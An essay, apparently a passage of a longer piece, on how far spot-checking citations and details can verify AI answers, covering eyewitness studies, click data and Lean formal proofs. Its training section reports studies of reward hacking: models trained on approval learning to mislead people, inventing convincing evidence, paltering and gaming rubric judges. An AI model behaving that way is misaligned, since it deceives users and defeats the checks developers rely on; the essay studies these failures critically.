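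A system can read the table and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the answer uses the figures to predict that the tenant will probably win, but the table shows that in most of the 1,204 cases the landlord never came to court. This landlord has already defended the deductions in writing and will probably come, so the prediction doesn't follow, even though both numbers are correct.

The figures may show little about the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is sound 70% of the time when the system read the report and 50% of the time when it didn't. If the tenant thinks the system is equally likely to have read the report or not, the chance that the conclusion is sound is 60% before checking. Finding both numbers in the table makes the tenant almost certain that the system read the report, but raises that chance only to about 70%.

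The gap can be wider in a research agent made of several components, because one component may copy the figures correctly from the report while another, which never saw the report, writes the conclusion. In the AI-Q system that Hirsch and colleagues examined, the component that wrote the agent's final report introduced most of the errors, so a correct figure was better evidence of accurate searching than of accurate writing. The tenant is then like White's police officer, who has a good description of the apartment and the safe but still doesn't know what is inside.

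The most useful details to check are therefore both obscure and close to the claim in doubt, as the two phones were in *Spinelli*. If the answer says the landlord in the 2014 case sent the list three days late, and the court refused even a cleaning charge the tenant had admitted owing, the tenant checking the answer can look for both facts in the decision. A system working from memory would probably not know them. The second also settles part of the question, because a court that refuses an admitted charge has applied the forfeiture rule to a justified deduction.

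### How people weigh details

Detail can be persuasive before anyone has checked it. White accepted in *Spinelli* that a sufficiently detailed report from an honest informant may, in effect, verify itself. If the informant describes the gambling equipment in an apartment and the furniture around it, a judge might infer that the informant has been inside. That reasoning depends on the informant's honesty, since a dishonest one could invent such details. It is a poor guide to AI answers because a model can also invent precise details, as TrajectoryKit did with its statistics. A precise figure is evidence about the rest of an answer only once someone has checked it and found it correct.

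Experiments with mock jurors suggest that irrelevant details can also be persuasive. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes two that he ran with Elizabeth Loftus and published in 1989. In the second, college students read a summary of a criminal case in which a prosecution eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defense eyewitness said it was someone else. Some students read that the defense witness had seen the culprit drop "a few store items", while others read that he had dropped a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. When the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47% of the students who read the vague version voted guilty, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed one.

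The students rated the more detailed witness's memory for the face as better, and they seem to have reasoned that someone who remembered the candy would also remember the face. But the details made no significant difference when nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items. In four later studies, Bell and a colleague found that minor details had no significant effect on how honest a witness seemed. So trivial details don't always persuade people, and the 41-point difference comes from a setup that drew attention to one witness's poor memory.

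The students' inference may also have been backwards. Bell cites a 1981 study by Gary Wells and Michael Leippe, in which witnesses who identified the culprit correctly were less accurate about peripheral details than those who didn't. Perhaps people who study a face pay less attention to what is around it. If the same pattern holds here, a correct detail about the candy has a ratio below 1, and jurors should trust the identification slightly less.

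People also react to inconsistent details. In *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness* (Berman, Narby and Cutler, 1995), 100 college students watched a simulated cross-examination. Students who saw the witness contradict earlier statements found the witness less credible and the defendant less culpable, whether the contradictions were about central or peripheral details. Contradictions about central details also led to fewer convictions. The students distinguished to some extent between important and minor mistakes, as the judges in the asylum cases tried to do.

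The psychologists Galit Nahari and Aldert Vrij proposed that liars want to sound detailed without getting caught, so they prefer details that nobody can check. A liar might describe a long conversation with a stranger but not mention paying by card in a shop with a camera. On this theory, an investigator can count the checkable details in a statement and treat a low count as a sign of lying.

This may not work for AI answers, because the theory assumes that the speaker is trying to avoid being caught. A model writing from memory is not trying to do that, and it will fabricate references even though they are among the easiest false statements to check. An answer may also have few checkable details because it is short or because the user asked for no citations. The six citations in the tenant's answer are therefore evidence of accuracy only to the extent that someone has looked them up, and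 they are not a sign of honesty.

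## Answers trained to pass the checks

Developers score a model's answers during training, often partly on their citations, so the parts a reader can check may become the best parts of the answer. Liars, by contrast, may avoid details that others can check.

### How a check loses its value

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that relies on scores. Developers repeat these steps over thousands of questions:

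1. The model writes several answers to one question.
2. A grader scores each answer. The grader may be a person, a "reward model" that predicts which answers people would prefer, or an AI judge with a list of criteria called a rubric.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

Anything that raises the score becomes more common, including things the developers didn't mean to reward.

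Suppose half of a system's answers are sound, and the tenant's citation check passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. The developers then train the system on its citations until nearly every answer passes. How much a pass is worth afterwards depends on whether the rest of the answer improved too. These numbers are invented:

| | Answers that are sound | Sound answers that pass | Unsound answers that pass | Chance that an answer is sound after a pass |
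|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Only the citations improve | 50% | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Everything improves | 80% | 98% | 90% | 81% |

In the last row, the tenant has more reason to trust the answer than before the training, but passing the check adds almost nothing, because the chance was already 80% before the check. A failed check is still informative. If only the citations improved, a failure would lower the chance from 50% to 17%, but only 6% of answers would fail.

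### What one reward measures

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, published the full reward they used to train a small model to search for sources and write research reports. The model wrote eight reports for each question, and each report's score had these parts:

| What earns the reward | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Meeting about seven criteria on content and reasoning, written in advance from source documents | 50% |
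| Following the required format, which includes citing something | 20% |
| Citing passages that support the claims | 12% |
| Citing in good form | 8% |
| Searching, up to six times | 10% |

For the 12%, an AI judge gives each claim two marks. The first, for coverage, is 1 if the retrieved passage fully supports a cited claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A claim with no citation gets 0 if the judge thinks it needs one and 1 if not. The second mark, for precision, is 1 if the passage is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two marks, so a claim scores 0.67 if its passage is relevant but only partly supports it, and 0 if the passage is irrelevant.

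The 8% of the reward for form depends mainly on whether the system retrieved the passages it cites. The model earns a little more for citing up to six different sources and for spreading the citations evenly through the report. *DR Tulu* (2025), the earlier project that Zhu and colleagues adapted, measured form only by the share of citations that matched a retrieved passage. In the newer reward, the number of sources and the spread of citations count for at most 2.4% of the total, but they concern only how the citations look.

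The judge's instructions also leave gaps in the measure of support. A passage "fully supports" a claim if it backs most of the claim's information. The claim that a late landlord forfeits even justified deductions might therefore get full marks when the cited decision never mentions justified deductions. A sentence that sums up claims already cited needs no citation, so it automatically gets full marks. The conclusion that the landlord must return everything could be such a sentence, although a bad conclusion might still lose marks under the separate criteria on reasoning.

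Training raised citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions from 83.9 to 91.5 and coverage from 61.4 to 72.2. The reports also covered more of the points in the benchmark's rubric, and that score rose from 78.4 to 86.4. However, half of the training reward was for content, so this improvement may not have come from the citation training.

### What people vote for

Developers can also train a model on people's approval, and people seem to approve of citations whether or not the citations support anything. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where visitors asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed AI systems and voted for the better one. In seven weeks the site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models, most of which could search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win.

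The researchers then had a language model compare each cited claim with the page it cited in about 800 of the conversations. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.29 in their statistical model). Irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. Some of the irrelevant citations led to loosely related pages, so voters would have had to read those pages to notice the problem.

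These are correlations. Longer answers also won more often, so voters may have been responding partly to something else about the answers with more irrelevant citations. But a developer who trained a model on these votes could still reward irrelevant citations nearly as much as good ones.

Naboulsi built a deliberately crude judge to see what such a reward would favor. It scored answers on four surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names seemed plausible, without checking whether the sources existed. When it compared answers from a model before and after post-training, the post-trained answer scored higher 86% of the time, even though post-trained models fabricate far more references. Almost all of that advantage came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, 856 of 904 pairs were ties.

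This shows only that a careless reward could encourage fabrication. In Naboulsi's data, most of the increase in the odds of a bad citation came before any scoring. Post-training usually begins with the model imitating example answers, and after that step the odds were already 10 times those of the base model. Training on preferences raised them to 17 times, and the final stage did not raise them further. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven".

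### The experiment on misleading people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training for approval can mislead people. The experiment used small models from the Llama 2 generation, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the score on people's judgments. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they could run their own tests on the programs.

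After training, people's approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more often correct. When the story model's reward came from a model of ordinary users' votes, approval of its answers rose by 9.4 points, again with little gain in accuracy. People also became worse at spotting mistakes, accepting 70% of that story model's wrong answers, up from 47%, and 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

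Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few outputs might not notice, since the developers are people too.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, undermines part of this. They examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the stories. The model answering the questions was given only the beginning of each story, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to choose the right option. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to be persuasive instead. When they gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

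The original researchers replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long sources. That is a fair description of the tenant, who can't read all of a state's case law, but a poor one of a developer who can give the grader the source. The two results are consistent if training rewards correct answers when the grader can see the evidence and convincing answers when it can't.

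*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, but the model made more unverified claims on a benchmark called Marketplace. It also did more "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. Checking individual facts can't catch paltering, because each fact is correct.

### When the check measures real support

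Training on citations can improve the answers themselves, not just their appearance. *MCite-RL* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from page images and marks the region its answer came from. When the researchers removed the rewards for accurate marking, citation precision fell from 36% to 21% and answer accuracy from 60% to 54%. Learning to point to the right evidence apparently helped the model answer correctly.

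Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their rubric rewarded true statements. They took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible false ones, and scored both versions. The original scored higher in 94% of the pairs, so a model can't easily get a high score from such a judge by making things up.

So the harm depends on the gap between what the grader measures and what the developers want. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect a growing gap. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, the model is learning to satisfy the training judge without improving its answers.

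A judge's mistakes can cause a gap between an answer's score and its quality. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers could earn high marks just by stating that they met the criteria. Late in one training run, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of the questions, so the rubric score could no longer be used to rank those answers. In response, the researchers told the judge to quote the text that satisfied each criterion.

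A more accurate judge doesn't help with things the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model trained with strong judges. Its answers gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 1.02 on overall quality. The rubric rewarded answers for including the right points and did not penalize false statements elsewhere. This is the worst case for a spot check, since what training checked improved while the rest got worse.

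Researchers have tried to close this gap by measuring more aspects of an answer. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also requires every part of the answer to be necessary and correct. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards a research agent only for steps that cited pages support, and checks whether those steps link to the final answer. In the tenant's case, that would mean rewarding the answer for citing sources for the deadline, its starting point and the forfeiture rule, and for showing how they lead to a full refund.

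### Checks that can't be predicted

The same problem came up in an online thread about judging books. One reader suggested spot-checking many books and then looking for features that predicted accuracy, such as the author's credentials or the density of citations. Elizabeth answered that a score based on citation density would be worthless as soon as it became popular, because authors would write the same book and "throw some citations in on top".

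The reader had already accepted that authors might game the score but said it should still work for older books. Another participant thought the forecasters would stay ahead because they could spot the gaming and adjust their predictions faster than authors could write new books.

That reply doesn't carry over to AI, because a model can adapt to a new score long before most readers notice that the score no longer means much. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained wrote 71,680 reports in about 750 hours of GPU time, or about four days on their eight GPUs.

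Elizabeth preferred checks that work as a process rather than a score. One author said that reading the spot checks was like having a "little shoulder-Elizabeth" while writing, which pushed the author to be more accurate. This may work partly because authors don't know which claims someone will look up, so it is safest to get them all right.

Random checks during training could work the same way. Suppose a grader can verify 14 of the 20 statements in the tenant's answer. If the grader always checks the first three, the model needs to get only those right to pass, but if the grader picks three of the 14 at random, the model can pass reliably only by getting all 14 right.

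The type of check also has to be unpredictable. In a study by Wen and colleagues, people judged a model's programs by writing their own tests. The model had never seen these tests, but people tended to write only a few simple ones. Because the model had been rewarded in training for passing the two simplest tests available, its wrong programs often passed the new tests too. When the researchers instead rewarded passing every available test, an average of 34 per problem, the programs improved and misled people far less often.

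Drawing statements at random doesn't help with the six that the grader can't verify. The answer is equally likely to pass whether those six are true or false, so the score doesn't reward the model for getting them right. Their accuracy may still improve if the skills that make the other 14 accurate also apply to them.

The grader could count unverifiable statements as failures, but the model might then learn to leave them out. The tenant would get a more accurate answer that never mentions the forfeiture rule. Developers have had a similar problem when rewarding factual accuracy, because a reward for the share of an answer's claims that are correct favors very short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that one method with such a reward also rewards detail and relevance to counter this.

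A lawyer may be able to verify statements that the tenant can't. A developer could pay lawyers to examine a small random sample of legal answers in full, and training would then favor getting the forfeiture rule right in every answer, since any of them might be in the sample. Even lawyers can't verify some statements, such as a prediction of how the state's highest court would rule on a question it has never considered. Until the court rules, a grader can only reward the prediction for sounding right, much like the reward model that never saw the stories.

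## Whether people check, and how well

Someone who spot-checks an AI answer has to open a source, judge correctly whether it supports the claim, and then adjust their trust in the unchecked statements by about the right amount. Researchers have good data on how often people open sources and some on how well they judge them, but know much less about how people adjust their trust in the rest of the answer.

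### How often people open sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

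The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew counted clicks only on the first three cited links. It also doesn't measure checking directly, since someone who doubts a summary may run another search instead. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that the gap in ordinary clicks remained after they allowed for the type of search and differences between people. They caution that this doesn't prove the summaries caused the gap.

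A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that Google's AI summaries reduce clicks to other sites. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 people install a browser extension, which hid the summaries from some of them for two weeks. In their latest figures, they estimate that a summary cuts unpaid clicks to outside sites by 39.8%. Links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks.

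People may click on citations more when they have come to read. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 Washington Post readers who searched the newspaper's archive in late 2024. Some got an AI answer citing up to five articles, and their share of searches followed by a click on a cited article was 14 percentage points higher. But Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click for more detail as well as to verify.

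Even people asked to judge an answer seldom open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on ChatGPT's references most often, at about 12% of the time. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5.

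People say they check AI answers more often than click data suggests. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links. If a third of people clicked a link in even one summary in five, the overall rate would be above 6%. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users of AI in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Most said they verified answers at least sometimes, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources. Click data doesn't capture looking elsewhere, which may explain part of the gap.

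### What citations do to people who don't open them

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. The researchers recruited 303 people online, and each person asked ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

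Participants saw no citations, one citation or five. The researchers found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so even the valid ones were added after the fact. Some participants instead saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

For their experiment, Ding and colleagues drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone, such as a mechanic repairing your car, means not monitoring them. They therefore expected people to trust an answer more if it came with a way to check it, and expected those who checked to be the ones who trusted it less.

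The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could easily be chance. After allowing for demographics, valid citations added about 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but 0.13 is a small effect. Their analysis also treats 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

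In this study, "checking" meant holding the mouse over a citation, which showed the source's web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. Those who saw five citations were more likely to check (59 of 101) than those who saw one (24 of 96).

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Doubt may have led them to check, as Baier's account suggests, or what they saw when they checked may have lowered their trust. We can't tell which from the study. If doubt came first, readers mostly check answers that already look suspicious. They are then least likely to check wrong answers that sound convincing, and training on people's approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

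### Judging what the source says

Opening a source helps, but less than one might expect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI system called Theta, which the researchers had set up to be wrong half the time. Half the answers came with three links to real and generally accurate sources. This table shows how often people's own final answers were correct:

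| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Sources, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, 63% of those who did open one still ended up with the wrong answer. The questions were hard by design, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got them right. People also chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

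In three of the wrong answers, Theta's explanation contradicted itself, so the error was visible without opening any links. One explanation put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have made the errors easier to spot. But looking for contradictions takes almost no effort, and the tenant can do it before opening any links.

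The form of the evidence matters too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge 15 AI-generated claims about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the claims were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw another AI's explanation of whether the claim was right. The researchers had told that AI to justify each claim, but it sometimes objected.

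| What people saw | Time per claim | Judgments that were correct | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

Chance could explain the differences in overall accuracy between the three groups, but the groups made different mistakes. If exactly 30% of the claims in each group were wrong, these averages imply that people with the full article caught about 74% of the errors, people with the paragraphs about 81%, and people with the AI explanation only about 40%. The last group did about as well overall as the others because they accepted nearly all the correct claims. All three groups were about equally confident.

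The form of evidence made little difference to accuracy on simple claims, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with the AI explanation. The tenant's forfeiture rule is more like a summary, so the tenant should read the decision instead of asking a chatbot why the decision supports the rule.

Evidence shown next to a claim can help people tell whether the claim is correct. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot's claims about a dataset came with citations that opened a small window showing the steps of the analysis. Participants who had these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than participants who got no explanation.

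### Adjusting trust in the rest

None of these experiments had people check one statement in an answer and then rate the others, but two come close.

Ding and colleagues compared how people rated the three answers before they checked a citation with how they rated the three after. They expected people who checked a random citation to trust the next answers less, but found no significant change. This looks like the Gell-Mann amnesia effect. In the earlier example of sound and unsound answers, one failed check should raise the chance that an answer is unsound from 20% to 67%. The comparison is loose, though, because each new answer was to a different question, and people may not have been able to tell from a web address alone that the citation was irrelevant.

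Irons and colleagues found that people with the AI explanation rated their trust in the AI that wrote the claims at 5.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article. All the claims came from the same AI, with the same average error rate. The people with the explanation missed the most errors, and they probably trusted the AI most because each missed error looked to them like a correct claim. Someone who misreads the sources they check can become more confident in an AI's answer for the same reason.

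People react when someone tells them whether an answer was right. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues attached confidence labels or sources to a chatbot's answers. These had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Outside an experiment, a tenant who asks a chatbot a legal question may not learn whether the answer was correct until they are in court.

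### What a check costs

Checking takes time, and an AI answer saves little if checking it takes almost as long as finding the answer directly. The times below, in minutes, are assumptions for the tenant's case:

| Task | With the AI answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the answer and opening its six links | 6 | 0 |
| Finding the statute | 0 | 10 |
| Reading the section on deposits | 6 | 6 |
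| Comparing the dates on the letters | 1 | 1 |
| Finding a court decision on forfeiture | 0 | 15 |
| Reading the decision | 15 | 15 |
| Searching for later decisions that overrule it | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 57 |

The AI answer saves the tenant 19 minutes of searching for sources. Reading takes as long either way, because the tenant needs to understand the same statute and decision.

A bad citation can eliminate the time the AI saves. If the 2014 decision doesn't exist, the tenant has to spend 15 minutes finding another, and the saving shrinks to 4 minutes. If the decision exists but doesn't support the rule, the tenant has to spend 15 minutes reading it to discover that, then 15 finding another and 15 reading that one. The total is then 68 minutes, 11 more than without the AI.

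The tenant could stop after 13 minutes, having checked everything except the forfeiture rule. Whether it's worth spending another 25 minutes on that rule depends on the stakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rule is wrong, and that demanding a full refund based on it would then cost the tenant $300 in court fees and a lost settlement. A check that reliably caught the error would be worth about $30. For someone who wants to know the height of a mountain, even one click may not be worth the time, so the 1% in Pew's data doesn't prove that people are careless.

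The time people spend checking varies widely. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source spent about two minutes on a question, compared with one minute for those who didn't. Elizabeth's thorough check of a single paragraph took at least 10 hours.

### Whether a light check is worse than none

Because thorough checks take a lot of time and effort, most people who check will do so lightly. One objection is that a light check may be worse than none, because it makes people confident without telling them much. A tenant who would have called a free legal advice line might skip the call after opening two links in an AI's answer.

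The experiments support the part about confidence. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of those answers were wrong. Most people hadn't opened the sources. In Irons and colleagues' study, people who saw an AI explanation missed far more errors than people who had the whole article, but were just as confident.

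But neither experiment shows that a light check leaves people worse off than no check. Adding sources to Theta's wrong answers also raised the share of people who got the question right, from 21.8% to 31.8%. Irons and colleagues had no group that judged the claims without evidence, but someone who accepted every claim would have been right 70% of the time and caught no errors. People with the AI explanation were right 80.8% of the time.

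A light check does harm only if the reader takes it to show more than it does. In the earlier example, finding the right year for the statute raised the chance that the system had read its source from 50% to 52%. A tenant who understands this has lost only a minute, but one who thinks the chance is now 90% may not call the advice line. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need a comparison group that can't check, and would have to record what people do next as well as how confident they feel.

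### What fact-checkers do differently

Professional fact-checkers often learn more from a short check because they leave the page they are checking, a practice researchers call lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and often judged it by features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking logo or domain name. The fact-checkers scanned the site briefly, then opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it. They reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

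In one task, participants compared pages from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had split from it over social issues. The fact-checkers all judged the Academy more reliable, but most of the students chose the College. The useful information was on other sites, so reading the College's page more carefully would not have helped much.

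The tenant can do the same with the tenants' association's website. A search for the association's name may show that it operates in another state, or that a law firm runs it to attract clients. Checking whether later cases overruled the 2014 decision is lateral reading too. But lateral reading won't show whether a source supports a particular claim, so the tenant still has to read the decision.

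Lateral reading has also become harder since that study. About 42% of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment triggered an AI summary, usually above the other results. A tenant who leaves one AI answer to search the web may therefore find another AI answer first, possibly based on the same pages. The tenant would do better to scroll past it to a page from a court, a government agency or a legal aid group.

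## Answers built so that a small check settles more

The tenant's lookups so far have given evidence about the unchecked parts of the answer, but none could prove the forfeiture rule. Some answers, though, come in a form that lets a short check settle the whole claim.

Factorisation is the simplest case. Suppose an AI system states that 8,633 is 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand would take 24 divisions, trying each prime number in order, but checking them takes one multiplication. Computer scientists call the factors a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a claim easy to verify. Multiplying them shows whether the claim is true even if the system copied or guessed them, so the reader doesn't have to judge how reliable the system is.

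A reader can reject a bad certificate just as quickly. GPT-4 gave 13 and 745 as factors of 9,677, but they multiply to 9,685. This rules out that pair but doesn't show that 9,677 is prime. To show that by hand, the reader would have to rule out every possible factor.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Few claims have a certificate as short as two numbers, but mathematicians can turn a proof into one by writing it formally. A formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer generally does the checking. With Lean, the system most popular among mathematicians, it works like this:

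1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem's statement in Lean's formal language.
2. They write the proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems already proved. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days.

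Nobody has to read those 13 million lines. Bańka and Chudziak calculated that a fixed number of checks gives less evidence about a prose answer as the answer gets longer, but a longer formal proof makes more work only for the computer. The reader has to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should, and then that the kernel accepted the proof.

A formal proof also exposes mistakes that expert readers miss. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

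### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was including Lean versions of many proofs and would add more. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalising mathematics.

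The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

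A spot check would probably have missed the sign error. A random sample of ten of the 722 manuscripts would have included none of the three bad ones about 96% of the time, and a checker who did pick one would still have had to notice the wrong sign. The kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

The soundness of the manuscripts with Lean code does not show that the others are just as sound. A manuscript can have a complete formal proof only if the kernel accepted it, so a perfect record in that group is guaranteed. To learn something about the others, we would need to know how many attempts at formalisation failed because the original argument was wrong. In notes that Fortnow (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI warns that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

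### What a person still has to judge

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4, the theorem would follow from a case that Fermat proved, and Lean's kernel would accept the proof.

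For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" and assumes that the code proves the main theorem is making the same mistake as a tenant who sees that a link opens and assumes that the court decision supports the claim.

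The statement may also take a long time to read, because the definitions it depends on must be read too. In Axiom's formalisation of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made it false. That is a good reason to believe the definitions are right, but it doesn't prove it.

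The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends that a Lean expert check whether the formal statement matches the claim. The exception is a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, because its maintainers have checked its versions of famous problems. Lean also lets authors add axioms, including false ones, or skip a proof with the command "sorry". One command lists what a proof relies on, and the list should include nothing other than Lean's three standard axioms.

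The checking software can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It was invalid, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker, accepted it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), is more hopeful in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The proof passed both programs only because of two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted it. His team fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the report.

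Lean now comes with four more checkers, and one command runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a formal proof that one of them, con-leche, will not accept a contradiction. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as the checker's developer recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Most readers are now more likely to misread the statement that was proved than to be misled by a faulty checker.

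A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so the written proof may still contain the original flaw. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that the theorem is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

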